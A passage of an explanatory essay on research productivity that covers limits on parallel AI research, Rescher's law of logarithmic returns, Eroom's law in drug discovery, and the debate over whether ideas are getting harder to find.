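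AI research has two constraints of this kind. First, some calculations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but only faster chips or other advances shorten each experiment. Second, AI researchers have to learn from one another's results and avoid duplicating one another's work. They can't try everything at once, because even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models, far too many to store or test.

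AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than human ones, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share their records immediately. Trammell expects this to considerably raise the limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, but only once. After that, the limit rises only as fast as parallelization technology improves, which is itself a research problem.

He describes three possible outcomes once AI does all the research. The technology with an r of 1.25 from the previous section illustrates them. It starts by growing at 10 percent a year, and each 1 percent of progress adds 1.25 percent to research effort. In the first case, parallelization technology improves at least as fast as research effort, so the limit never matters and the equations still reach infinity in year 40. In the second, parallelization technology improves faster than the technology itself but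 more slowly than research effort. If the limit rises by 1.1 percent for each 1 percent of progress and applies from the start, growth still accelerates, but the equations don't reach infinity until year 100. In the third, the limit rises by exactly 1 percent for each 1 percent of progress, and growth stays at 10 percent a year.

Past growth rates can't show which case applies. Trammell thinks research in the past was usually short of researchers rather than ways to coordinate them, so the limit would have left little trace in the data. If AI software has improved more slowly than the research effort behind it, there will be no explosion on fixed inputs, with or without the limit. If it has improved faster, the usual models predict an explosion, but Trammell's model allows any of the three cases.

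Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. This would show at what group size extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools raise that size. The fixed period matters because a longer test would mix the effects of crowding with those of the rising difficulty of further improvements.

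He does not claim that these limits will prevent an intelligence explosion. Automation could also speed up research in ways that don't depend on the number of researchers, for example by making each AI researcher more intelligent or giving a team more varied ways of thinking than a human team has.

### When the ceiling keeps rising

Research can keep accelerating despite a ceiling on the total speed-up if that ceiling keeps rising. With a σ of 0.5, automating 80 percent of research tasks puts the ceiling at 25-fold. Automating half of the remaining tasks raises it to 100-fold, and automating half of the tasks still left raises it to 400-fold. If each round of progress lets AI take over enough of the remaining human tasks, the ceiling can rise faster than research gets harder, even if AI never does everything. Tadepalli finds that this can sustain acceleration if AI also becomes efficient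 enough to supply the extra research.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, note that standard growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. Their related objection is that many arguments about bottlenecks never specify how much growth the bottlenecks would still allow. The models of Benjamin Jones and of Jones and Tonetti now provide such figures, and they allow very large gains once automation is nearly complete. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long it will take to reach that point. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only after the vast majority of weak links are gone, which delays the largest benefits.

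New technology can also create new human tasks. Benjamin Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's example of particle physics, where computers transformed important parts of the work but people still do a large share of it. If new human tasks appear as fast as AI takes over old ones, the limit on the total speed-up doesn't rise.

Jones and Tonetti's historical figures give a rough idea of how fast automation would need to proceed. In the private business sector, the share of tasks left to people fell by about 1.7 percent a year. At that rate and a σ of 0.3, the ceiling would rise by 2.4 percent a year, less than half of the 5.3 percent needed to hold American growth steady without extra researchers. In the computer industry, the share fell by 4.2 percent a year, which would raise the ceiling by 6 percent a year, slightly more than needed. Both rates describe the production of goods and services,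 and nobody has a comparable series for research.

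## Historical records of science and drug discovery

Records of research output go back to the nineteenth century and show how a field's output changed as its resources grew. In drug discovery, they also show how output changed when several important research tools became far cheaper.

### Rescher's law of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher made the best-known argument from such records in his book *Scientific Progress* (1978). He started from what he called Planck's principle of increasing effort, after the physicist Max Planck, which holds that every advance in science makes the next one harder. He then observed that the people and money going into science had grown exponentially, while first-rate discoveries had arrived at a roughly steady pace. Owen Cotton-Barratt recounts in an essay on setting research priorities that Rescher inferred a law of logarithmic returns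 from this. Under this law, the number of first-rate discoveries rises with the logarithm of the resources invested, so every tenfold increase in resources adds the same number of discoveries.

No economy can increase its research budget exponentially for ever. Once budgets stop growing, the law implies that discoveries will continue, but at longer and longer intervals, which Rescher called "logarithmic retardation". *Peirce and Rescher on Scientific Progress and Economy of Research* (1981), a review essay, describes science under these conditions as approaching zero growth without reaching it. The total number of discoveries would still eventually pass any given figure.

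Rescher (1996), in *Technological Escalation and the Exploration Model of Natural Science*, attributes the rising cost of progress to instruments. Researchers start with what they can observe under everyday conditions, then move to higher pressures and particle energies, lower temperatures and fainter signals. Each generation of equipment makes a new range of conditions observable, typically by improving some capacity about tenfold. Once researchers have made the major discoveries it allows, further work with the same equipment achieves little, and the next generation costs more. Rescher borrows an illustration from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which a fisherman using a net with a two-inch mesh misses every smaller fish, however often he casts it.

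Research can't advance by repeating past work, whereas a factory can profit from doing so for years. Rescher's example is the emanation electroscope, a device for measuring how quickly a gas loses its radioactivity. Researchers used it at the start of the twentieth century, graduate students learned on it in the 1930s, and high schools eventually bought a cheap version. By then, research laboratories had stopped using theirs.

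Rescher sees no intrinsic limit to discovery. His logarithmic law follows if each generation of equipment yields about as many major discoveries as the last but costs a fixed number of times more. On this account, a tool that only speeds up thinking has limited value, because the next discoveries depend on data that existing equipment can't produce. AI might also make equipment cheaper to design and build, but a one-time cut that lowered every generation's cost by the same fraction wouldn't change the cost ratio between generations, which determines how quickly progress slows.

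### What the law implies for a fixed speed-up

Suppose the first discovery costs C and each later one costs a times as much as the one before. The total effort needed for N discoveries is then

K = C · (a^N − 1) / (a − 1)

Turning this round gives

N = ln[1 + (a − 1)K/C] / ln a

When K is large, N rises with the logarithm of total effort, which matches Rescher's law. If the field's budget is constant, K grows in proportion to time and the number of discoveries grows logarithmically. If the budget grows exponentially at a rate g, K soon grows at the same rate, and the field makes a constant g/ln a discoveries per year. A fixed speed-up eventually multiplies K by m, which adds ln m/ln a discoveries.

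The table shows when a field makes each discovery if the first costs one year of the field's starting budget and each later one costs twice as much as the one before. The last column assumes that each discovery improves a technology by 25 percent.

| Discovery | Constant budget | Constant budget, tools double productivity | Budget doubles every 10 years | Technology level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | year 1 | year 0.5 | year 1 | 1.25 |
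| 2nd | year 3 | year 1.5 | year 2.7 | 1.56 |
| 5th | year 31 | year 15.5 | year 16.5 | 3.1 |
| 10th | year 1,023 | year 511.5 | year 61.7 | 9.3 |
| 11th | year 2,047 | year 1,023.5 | year 71.6 | 11.6 |

With a constant budget, tools that double productivity bring the tenth discovery forward by five centuries. This amounts to one extra discovery, because the field with tools makes its eleventh at almost the same time as the field without them makes its tenth. Tools that raised productivity tenfold would add 3.3 discoveries. If the budget keeps doubling every decade, tools that double productivity eventually bring each discovery forward by about ten years.

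Rescher's slowdown appears when a long period of budget growth ends. In an example where discoveries had been arriving every ten years, the next three take 14, 29 and 58 years. If tools double research productivity when the budget stops growing, those intervals shorten to 7, 14 and 29 years, so the slowdown starts one discovery later.

The same record looks much less gloomy if each discovery is a proportional improvement, as in the generation-by-generation example. If every discovery multiplies the technology level by b, then A = b^N relative to the start, and so

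A = [1 + (a − 1)K/C]^(ln b/ln a)

If each discovery takes a times as much effort as the last and multiplies the level of technology by b, then technology follows a power law in total effort, with a difficulty exponent β of ln a/ln b. When effort per discovery doubles and each discovery improves technology by 25 percent, β is 3.1, which matches the estimate for the American economy. If effort grows exponentially, discoveries arrive at a steady rate and technology grows exponentially. Kortum's search model has the same property, with record-breaking draws in place of discoveries.

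Cotton-Barratt uses this point to explain the experience curve, the common finding that doubling the production of a good cuts its cost by a fixed percentage. This follows from logarithmic returns if learning effort is proportional to production and if breakthroughs multiply, so that two breakthroughs that would each halve the cost together cut it to a quarter. If production also grows exponentially, as it has for computer chips, the result is Moore's law, the regular doubling of chip density. Cotton-Barratt therefore suggests that the progress of chips and the rising cost of new drugs, which most people regard as opposites, come from the same mechanism. Bloom and colleagues found that progress in chips has also needed exponentially more researchers. Chips differ from drugs in that improvements to a chip compound, while a new asthma drug does not improve an existing malaria drug.

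### Tests on longer records

Wagner-Döbler (2001), in *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, tested Rescher's logarithmic law on nineteenth-century mathematics and physics by comparing the number of first-rate contributors with the total number of contributors. The law fitted both disciplines except in their early phases, when a square-root law fitted better. If a field grows from 100 contributors to 10,000, the number of first-rate contributors grows tenfold under a square-root law but only doubles under a simple logarithmic one.

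New tools would therefore be worth more in a young field, where doubling the effective workforce would raise first-rate output by 41 percent regardless of the field's size. In a mature field, the same doubling would add a fixed number of discoveries, which would be a shrinking percentage of the total as the field grew.

Wagner-Döbler found that returns fell in the same way in physics and mathematics. This fits poorly with Rescher's explanation, because nineteenth-century mathematicians did not need successive generations of new equipment. The burden of knowledge, or a search through an unchanging pool of ideas, could explain the decline in both fields. The relationship between the size of the workforce and the number of first-rate contributors also varied widely between periods, which Wagner-Döbler took as a sign that scientific progress comes in cycles. A burst of discoveries in the decade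 after a new tool arrives would therefore be weak evidence that the tool had changed the long-run trend.

Cotton-Barratt reached the law by starting with a theory about the cost of problems, and learned of Rescher's work only afterwards. Suppose a field has ten problems that cost between $1 million and $10 million to solve, ten that cost between $10 million and $100 million, and so on. If researchers solve the cheapest first, each further batch of ten takes about ten times as much money. This explanation doesn't depend on instruments, and Cotton-Barratt also applies it outside research, to personal spending. People buy clean water before they buy a mansion, and quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption. The theory implies higher returns at the very start of a field, in line with Wagner-Döbler's result, and lower returns near the end, when solvable problems run out.

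In *Pushing the Complexity Barrier*, Gros examines human life expectancy, which has risen linearly for 170 years, and 50 years of improvement in computer weather forecasts. He concludes that measurable results rise much more slowly than the resources committed to them, at least in established fields.

One reason to expect this in weather forecasting is that small errors in the initial measurements grow roughly exponentially as a forecast runs forward. Each extra day of useful forecasting therefore requires cutting those errors by about the same factor. Forecasters have also had computers, which improved exponentially because of work outside the field. These improvements were enough to keep forecasts getting better, but not exponentially.

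Life expectancy is a looser test because sanitation, nutrition and income have raised it as well as research. The apparent pace of progress also depends heavily on the scale used. Among adults, the risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age, so halving that risk at all ages adds only about eight years of life. A steady percentage fall in adult death rates is therefore exponential progress when measured by death rates, but linear progress when measured by lifespan.

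Cotton-Barratt gives an example in which investment in medical research grows by 3 percent a year and healthy life expectancy rises by six months a decade. Under the logarithmic law, each 3 percent increase in total resources then adds 0.6 months. Tools that doubled the productivity of all medical research would eventually add about 14 months, as much as the existing trend adds in 23 years.

Gros recommends funding many small and medium-sized projects instead of a few large ones. If a project's results rise with the square root of its budget, one project with a budget of 100 units makes 10 units of progress, while four projects with 25 units each make 20 in total. The calculation only works if small projects can make separate discoveries. In the fields Rescher had in mind, a project with a quarter of the money needed for an accelerator would make no discoveries.

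### Whether anyone can count first-rate discoveries

All the evidence for a logarithmic law depends on which discoveries count as first-rate. Rescher (2006), in *Quality Retardation*, argues that the higher the standard, the more slowly the number of findings that meet it grows. Wagner-Döbler found constant or even increasing returns in nineteenth-century mathematics when the output was new formulas, theorems and axioms, which he called a kind of scientific "mass production". An AI system that multiplied the number of theorems might therefore have much less effect on the number that mathematicians consider important.

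Cotton-Barratt doubts that the number of eminent contributors is a good proxy for progress, partly because recognition is scarce. The Nobel committee awards at most one physics prize a year, to at most three people, so the number of laureates can't grow exponentially however fast physics advances. Textbooks and histories of science also have limited room. A steady count of great discoveries could mean that discoveries have become harder, or simply that people remember about the same number from each decade. Recent work is also at a disadvantage, because nobody knows yet which parts of it will matter.

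The choice of measure can even make the law true by definition. In *Epistemetrics*, Rescher renames the law after the historian Edward Gibbon and relates it to how people organise knowledge. If every heading in a classification covers ten entries, a thousand entries need three levels of headings and a million need six. Knowledge measured by the number of levels therefore always rises with the logarithm of the amount of information. This measure also gives the wrong result when a discovery simplifies a subject, as the unified theory of electricity and magnetism did.

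These objections don't overturn Planck's principle, because records that use years of life or numbers of new medicines also show rising effort. But the objections make it hard to tell from counts of great discoveries whether returns are logarithmic or merely diminishing.

### Eroom's law

Drug approvals are easier to count. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides on each drug at the time, without waiting for the judgment of historians, and has no quota for approvals. For decades it approved 20 to 30 new drugs a year while companies spent more and more on research. Approvals per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, halving roughly every nine years. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues named this trend Eroom's law, after "Moore" spelled backwards.

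The name "Eroom's Law" draws attention to the contrast between the falling productivity of drug research and the improvement in its tools. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* lists DNA sequencing, computer-aided drug design, X-ray crystallography (which reveals the shapes of proteins) and high-throughput screening (which tests large collections of compounds automatically). Laboratories widely adopted these and other methods between 1950 and 2010, and many became orders of magnitude cheaper. The gains resembled those of computer chips, and sequencing improved even faster.

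Drug approvals have held steady while budgets have grown exponentially, as Rescher's law of logarithmic returns predicts. Cotton-Barratt cites this pattern in support of the law, though he allows that the loss of easy discoveries may not be the whole cause. The same pattern would appear if approvals hardly depended on spending and companies spent more because they could afford to. A spending freeze would gradually reduce the number of new drugs under Rescher's law, but might make little difference if budgets had simply followed profits.

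Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes. They called the first "better than the Beatles", because a new drug has to beat a growing back catalogue of good old ones. When a drug's patent expires, its price often falls to around a tenth, but it works as well as before. Cheap generic versions made up about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90 percent now. Competition from generics pushes companies towards diseases that earlier researchers failed to treat. Thinking of a treatment for those diseases may be no harder than it ever was, but finding one that works is much harder.

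Another cause was the "cautious regulator". Since the thalidomide disaster, which led to a stricter American law in 1962, each drug scandal has tended to tighten the rules, and they rarely loosen again. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, an interview with Pablo Lubroth, Scannell said he might now rename this cause, since regulators reflect what society wants and few people would accept the way doctors experimented on patients in the 1950s. The researchers also blamed a tendency to "throw money at it", which high profits encouraged until about 2000. The remaining cause was a bias towards brute force. Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and mass screening would improve the odds of a drug working in people, and clinical success rates stayed flat for fifty years despite those tools.

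Of the four causes, only the back catalogue of existing drugs closely resembles the difficulty exponent β, because in that case past progress itself raises the cost of the next advance. Tighter rules and looser budgets raised the cost of a drug for other reasons. Anyone who estimated β from approvals and spending alone would attribute the entire increase in cost to the difficulty of discovery.

### Why cheaper tools made so little difference

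Scannell's later explanation centres on the animals, cell cultures and computer simulations that researchers use to decide which drugs to try in people. About 90 percent of projects fail in human trials, although nearly all presumably worked in the laboratory. The usefulness of these laboratory models depends on their predictive validity, or how closely their ranking of drugs matches the ranking that tests in patients would give. By Scannell's calculations, raising the correlation between the two rankings by 0.1 can help as much as screening a hundred times as many compounds.

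Researchers also tend to stop using the best laboratory models once those models have led to good drugs. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so researchers used them to find excellent drugs. Those drugs became cheap generics, which left little money to be made from new treatments for the same diseases. Companies were left with conditions such as advanced cancer and Alzheimer's disease, for which the laboratory models are poor. The models in use therefore became worse on average at predicting human results, even as the tools for making and testing compounds improved.

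Companies have weak incentives to fix this. A company can patent a new molecule, but if it builds a better disease model and uses it to find a promising target, competitors learn about the target from the first human trials and can pursue it without having paid for the model. Academics advance their careers more by publishing exciting findings than by spending years checking whether a mouse responds to drugs as people do.

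As in the bottleneck models, the tools greatly sped up tasks that accounted for only part of the cost of a drug. If laboratory work made up a third of that cost, making that work free would yield only 50 percent more drugs per dollar. Raising the success rate in human trials from 10 to 20 percent would halve the number of candidates a company has to test for each approval.

Nobody knows how fast productivity would have fallen without the tools. If together they made drug research ten times as productive over the sixty years, productivity would otherwise have fallen a thousandfold, halving every six years. The tools would then have been very valuable even though productivity kept falling.

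The decline in approvals per billion dollars stopped around 2010. Approvals have roughly doubled since then, and Scannell told Lubroth that the number per billion dollars has been more or less flat. At the old rate, it would have fallen by another two thirds in fifteen years. But the newer drugs treat fewer patients each, partly because companies have turned to rare diseases. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024), a review of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials, found that productivity had stabilised since 2012 but had not made a sustained recovery. It puts the cost of a new drug at more than $3.5 billion and attributes this to the number of failures late in testing.

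Scannell attributes the recent improvement largely to genetics. For some rare diseases with a simple genetic cause, researchers can now identify the patients who share it and build laboratory models that predict fairly well how those patients will respond to a drug. Genetic tools had been getting cheaper for decades, but they visibly increased approvals only where they helped researchers better choose which drug to test in which patients.

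### Whether the same will happen with AI

Scannell expected AI to have only a modest effect on drug research in the near term, because AI had progressed mostly in chemistry, which was not what held the industry back. He also pointed out that computers had helped drug researchers throughout the decades of decline. The essay treats AI largely as statistical pattern recognition, which no longer describes systems that can plan experiments and write their own software. But its argument about data still applies. An AI system that learns from misleading animal tests will produce misleading predictions. Scannell told Lubroth that this "simply increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second".

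AI might still do better than the earlier tools. Each of those improved one or two steps, while AI could in principle take over many, including the choice of which drugs to test. Scannell is enthusiastic about a few companies that start from human data and use AI to learn more from it. If these companies raise the success rate in patients, they will speed up the stage that matters most.

Much of the decline described by Eroom's law also has causes specific to medicine. A mathematician doesn't need a regulator's permission to publish a proof, and a programmer can test a change in minutes without recruiting patients. The record of drug research is therefore a poor guide to how quickly such fields would advance with the same tools. It is still evidence against the idea that steady improvement in a tool is enough to offset the rising cost of progress, because approvals per dollar kept falling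 during decades in which sequencing became exponentially cheaper.

Approvals per dollar could also stay flat even if AI made every laboratory more productive. High prices for cancer drugs have attracted so much investment that about 1,500 compounds were in human trials by 2018, many of them aimed at the same few targets. Scannell suspects that this crowding has raised the failure rate. If AI makes candidates cheaper to produce, companies may send more of them into the same crowded areas, and much of the gain would then go to whoever controls the remaining bottlenecks.

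Any large benefit from AI may take decades to arrive. Scannell cites David Shaywitz's comparison with American factories, which at first replaced their steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the old belts and shafts. Productivity barely changed until owners rebuilt the factories with power at each workstation, which took another 20 or 30 years. Scannell suspects that many biotech companies that call themselves AI-native have so far added AI without reorganizing their work around it.

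## Measured research productivity in chips, farming, medicine and whole economies

Drug research has to deal with regulators and patient trials, which few other fields do, so its record might be exceptional. Bloom and colleagues looked for the same decline in computer chips, four crops, cancer and heart disease, hundreds of companies and the American economy as a whole, and found it almost everywhere. Most values of the difficulty exponent β in debates about AI come from their paper or its method, so those values depend on how they measured effort and progress.

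### Counting researchers and results

Research effort here means the number of researchers that a budget could hire at the average income of American men with at least four years of college. In an example from Clancy's review of the evidence for the OECD, a scientist earns $20,000 in 1950 and $80,000 in 2000, after inflation, while an industry's research budget rises from $20 million to $80 million. Each budget could hire 1,000 scientists at that year's wage, so effort has not changed. If half the money goes on salaries, the industry employs 500 scientists in both years.

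This method partly corrects for differences in researchers' talent. If companies hire the best researchers first, later recruits should earn less and so add less to the total. Bloom and colleagues give this as one reason for setting the parallel-work exponent λ to 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that setting λ to 0.75 lowers their β for the economy from 3.1 to 2.4.

The measure of progress differs by field. For the whole economy, it is growth in total factor productivity, the output businesses get from a given amount of labour and capital. For chips, it is growth in the number of transistors on a processor, which is about 35 percent a year. For crops, it is growth in harvest per acre, smoothed to remove the effects of weather. For companies, it is growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker.

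Few records divide medical research spending by disease, so the economists measured effort by counting scientific publications about each disease, or only those about clinical trials. They measured progress in years of life saved, multiplying the share of deaths the disease causes by the years of life each victim loses and by the percentage fall in the disease's death rate. For example, if a disease causes a fifth of deaths and shortens each victim's life by ten years, a 5 percent fall in its death rate saves 100 years of life per 1,000 people.

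### Results by field

The table gives the main results from the 2017 working paper, except for the economy's β, which was 3.4 in the working paper and 3.1 in the version the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

| Field | Period | Research effort | Research productivity | Years to halve | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 1930s–2000s | up 23-fold | down 41-fold | 13 | 3.1 |
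| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | up 18-fold | down 18-fold | 10 | 0.2 |
| Corn, breeding only | 1969–2009 | up 23-fold | down 52-fold | 7 | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 5.3-fold | down 12-fold | 11 | 4.5 |
| Cotton, breeding only | 1969–2009 | up 10.6-fold | down 3.8-fold | 21 | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | up 1.7-fold | up 1.7-fold | – | −0.9 |
| Breast cancer, trials | 1975–2006 | up 16-fold | down 23-fold | 7 | – |
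| Heart disease, trials | 1968–2011 | up 24-fold | down 25-fold | 10 | – |
| Company sales | three decades | up 3.8-fold | down 9.2-fold | 6 | 1.1 |

In the whole economy, most of the fall in research productivity reflects the rise in research effort, and the rest reflects growth slowing by a little under half. Research productivity fell by just over 5 percent a year on average, which is the source of the 13-year doubling time for research effort in the growth models. Measured effort grew more slowly, by 4.3 percent a year, doubling about every 16 years. The decline in research productivity was uneven. Between the 1980s and the 2000s it fell only 1.7-fold, and at that pace it would take 26 years to halve.

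The chip figure covers 30 semiconductor companies and 11 equipment makers. Their research effort rose between 8-fold and 26-fold, depending on how much of their research counts as work on chips. Intel alone would give a 347-fold increase, but only because it did just 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971.

The crop results depend even more on what counts as relevant research. Research on breeding and genetic engineering grew much faster than research on pesticides and herbicides, so including the latter lowers the estimate of β in every case and turns it negative for cotton. Corn yields, like chips, improved mostly through closer packing. Clancy reports in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* that a corn plant in Iowa produced about as much in 1963 as in 2020, but farmers now fit more than twice as many plants on each acre.

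In medicine, research productivity for cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s, then fell. Each publication about a cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. Drug approvals per unit of research effort also fell about fivefold between 1970 and 2014.

The company data cover more of the economy but measure innovation poorly, since sales can also rise when a company enters a new market. The main sample also leaves out companies in decades when they shrank. When the economists put many of these companies back by treating any growth rate below 1 percent as 1 percent, research productivity still fell 7.9-fold over three decades. About 12 percent of companies in the original three-decade sample became more productive at research.

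Other countries show a similar but less uniform pattern. According to Clancy, Boeing and Hünermund (2020) found about the same decline in research productivity in German companies as in American ones, and a steeper decline in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa (2019) found a decline in manufacturing in all five rich countries they studied. Their results for information services were mixed, with research productivity rising in Germany.

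### How chips can have a steep decline and a small exponent

Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet the exponent for chips is about a fifteenth as large. The reason is that β measures how much harder research gets for each step of progress, whereas the yearly decline also depends on how many steps a field takes in a year. For a field growing at a steady rate,

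β = yearly fall in research productivity / yearly growth of technology

For chips, this is 6.8 divided by 35, or 0.2. For the economy, it is about 5 divided by about 1.6, or 3.1.

For chips, β is 0.2, so each doubling of chip density reduces research productivity by 13 percent. Density doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, which reduced research productivity by a factor of 18 in total. For the whole economy, β is 3.1, so each doubling of the technology level reduces research productivity by 88 percent, but that level has not doubled twice since the 1930s.

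Chip companies kept hiring researchers because better chips were useful in so many industries. Bloom and colleagues suggest that demand grew fast enough to justify this research despite its falling productivity. If so, research productivity in chips fell quickly because companies expanded their research, not because chips are unusually hard to improve.

Different measures of research effort also change the exponent for chips, β, by only 0.08, from 0.14 if effort rose 8-fold to 0.22 if it rose 26-fold. But the estimates for corn differ by nearly three, depending on whether research on crop protection is counted.

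### Percentages or bushels

In *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, Guzey, Rischel and colleagues argue that the results depend on an arbitrary definition of an idea. For the same chips and researchers, research became 18 times less productive if an idea raises the number of transistors by a fixed percentage, but 64,000 times more productive if it adds a fixed number of transistors. The second figure is so large because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971.

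Clancy reports that American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose from about 100 bushels an acre to 150. The gain was a fairly steady 1.5 bushels a year, so the growth rate fell from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Progress became harder by the standard of Bloom and colleagues, which uses growth rates, but one could argue that research stayed as productive as before because it added about the same number of bushels each year.

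In the idea production function, a β of exactly 1 means that constant effort produces constant yearly gains in absolute units. For chips, β is below 1, so research productivity falls when gains are measured in percentages but rises when they are measured in units. For the American economy, it falls on both measures. The economy's technology level has roughly tripled since the 1930s, so a 41-fold fall in percentage growth per unit of effort means a more than tenfold fall in absolute gains.

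Research productivity in corn breeding also fell when measured in bushels. Yields have risen roughly in a straight line, as Guzey and colleagues say, but by the narrower measure, research on corn rose 23-fold over the same decades. Each extra bushel therefore took more than 20 times as much breeding research. Clancy's example gives a lower exponent because it uses agricultural research as a whole, which grew much less than research on corn seeds.

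Guzey and colleagues make a stronger case that the measures are inconsistent. Bloom and colleagues measure medical progress in years of life because life expectancy has risen in a straight line, yet they use percentages for crop yields, which have also risen in a straight line. Guzey and colleagues calculate that medical research became 1.2 times as productive between 1975 and 2006 on a logarithmic scale of difficulty, in which each extra year of life takes more ideas than the last. The medical results are therefore the least useful for estimating how quickly research gets harder, and Bloom and colleagues do not calculate a β for them.

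A fixed speed-up has the same effect on output whichever units are used, but the acceleration looks permanent in absolute units and fades in percentages. Suppose corn yields stand at 150 bushels, β is 1 and research effort is constant. Tools that double research productivity permanently raise the yearly gain from 1.5 bushels to 3, and initially raise the growth rate from 1 percent to 2. After 50 years, the yield is 300 bushels with the tools and 225 without them, and growth has slowed to 1 percent with the tools and 0.67 percent without them.

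### Whether the measures capture innovation

Chip companies also work on energy efficiency, and seed companies on drought resistance, which don't necessarily raise the number of transistors or bushels. As an exercise, Guzey and colleagues try to eliminate the 18-fold rise in chip research. Excluding research on products other than semiconductors reduces it to 8-fold, as Bloom and colleagues also report. Guzey and colleagues then suppose that half of the remaining work concerned other uses of semiconductors, that the average researcher became a quarter as productive because the best people moved into software, and that ageing companies became half as efficient. With all these adjustments, chip research falls by half instead of rising 18-fold.

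Guzey and colleagues call it extremely unlikely that the effort needed to double chip density stayed constant. They use this result to show how much depends on unmeasured factors. The assumption about talent affects the result most, but wages should already reflect part of the change in talent if companies pay less for less able researchers.

Clancy accepts that research has shifted towards other goals but doubts the shift is large enough to explain the results. It would explain the whole chip result only if the share of research aimed at density had fallen from 100 percent to about 5 percent. For corn, the share aimed at higher yields would need to have fallen by 83 to 95 percent.

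The figures for the whole economy have a different weakness, which is that total factor productivity rises and falls with recessions, regulation and management as well as technology. Guzey and colleagues point out that total factor productivity fell by about 2 percent in the United States between 1973 and 1982, while crop yields rose by 16 percent and the number of transistors on a chip went from 3,500 to 134,000. In Italy it was lower in 2019 than in 1970. The measure also largely leaves out free products such as Wikipedia, which replaced encyclopedias that people paid for.

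These are good reasons to distrust the exact exponent, but weaker reasons to doubt that research productivity fell. If official figures had missed one percentage point of growth every year since the 1930s, β would be nearer 2 than 3. If research productivity had stayed constant while effort rose 23-fold, growth would also have risen 23-fold, to tens of percent a year, and official figures could not plausibly have missed that much.

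Guzey and colleagues also object that studies of single technologies miss the invention of new ones. A study of vacuum tubes would have shown diminishing returns and missed the transistor. This objection applies less to the data on diseases and companies, because doctors can switch to a new kind of treatment and companies can switch to any technology that makes money. Research productivity fell by those measures as well.

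### Harder to find ideas, or harder to profit from them

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) instead studies the two links between research and growth separately. Fort and colleagues matched patents to Census Bureau records of American private-sector employers from 1977 on.

The researchers found no general weakening of the link from research to patents. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose between 1977 and 2017. When a company doubled its research spending, its patents rose by about 20 percent at the start of the period and by about 39 percent at the end. The researchers don't claim that the extra spending caused all of the extra patents, but they compared different years at the same company, so the result doesn't simply reflect differences between companies.

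The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and this relationship was strongest in the later years. The growth that companies shared regardless of their own patents did decline, especially after 2002.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, blames markets that no longer shift business to the most productive companies. It reports that breakthrough patents per research dollar had tripled since 1977, while the stock-market value of the average patent had fallen. In *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, EIG, a policy research group, suggests other causes, including lobbying by large companies and slower workforce growth.

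A Census Bureau working paper, *The Rising Returns to R&D* (2025), also found rising returns to research in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. But it concluded that research became obsolete faster and that rivalry between companies increased sharply. A company can earn a high return by taking customers from a competitor, so companies' returns can rise while the economy gains little.

Patent counts are an imperfect measure of ideas. Argente, Baslandze and colleagues (2025), in *Patents to Products*, found that market leaders' patents bring in more revenue than their new products can explain, and are associated with less innovation by competitors. In their model, large companies file some patents mainly for protection. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that ideas outside the patent system may have become harder to find. But they argue that if patent quality had fallen, the link between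 patents and growth should have weakened, and it did not.

They also suggest that the shared decline in growth may come from weaker spillovers, meaning that companies gain less from one another's ideas. An idea that helps fewer other companies contributes less to national growth, even if it is as easy to patent as before. If spillovers have weakened, the disagreement with Bloom and colleagues is narrower than the two papers' titles imply. The chip results are also hard to attribute to markets, because the number of transistors on a processor directly measures what engineers achieved.

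For the economy as a whole, Fort and colleagues identify a gap in the method used by Bloom and colleagues, which attributes the whole decline in research productivity to the rising level of technology and can fit any record with a suitable β for each field and period. If half of the decline came from worse markets, β would be about 1.5. An AI tool that doubled research productivity would then eventually raise the technology level by more than 50 percent, instead of 25 percent. But the benefit would depend on the tool's ideas reaching the market, and EIG warns that even millions of AI researchers might not bring a boom if the main obstacles are in the market.

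### Centuries of acceleration

In *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"*, the writer Jason Crawford accepts the findings of Bloom and colleagues but notes that growth has sped up over the long run. If rising difficulty were all that mattered, he argues, progress would have been fastest among hunter-gatherers, who had every easy discovery still ahead of them. People must therefore have improved their means of finding ideas, or put more resources into the search, faster than ideas became harder to find. Crawford regards the slowdown of the past fifty years as an aberration that rising difficulty only partly explains, and he sees no reason for the older pattern to end.

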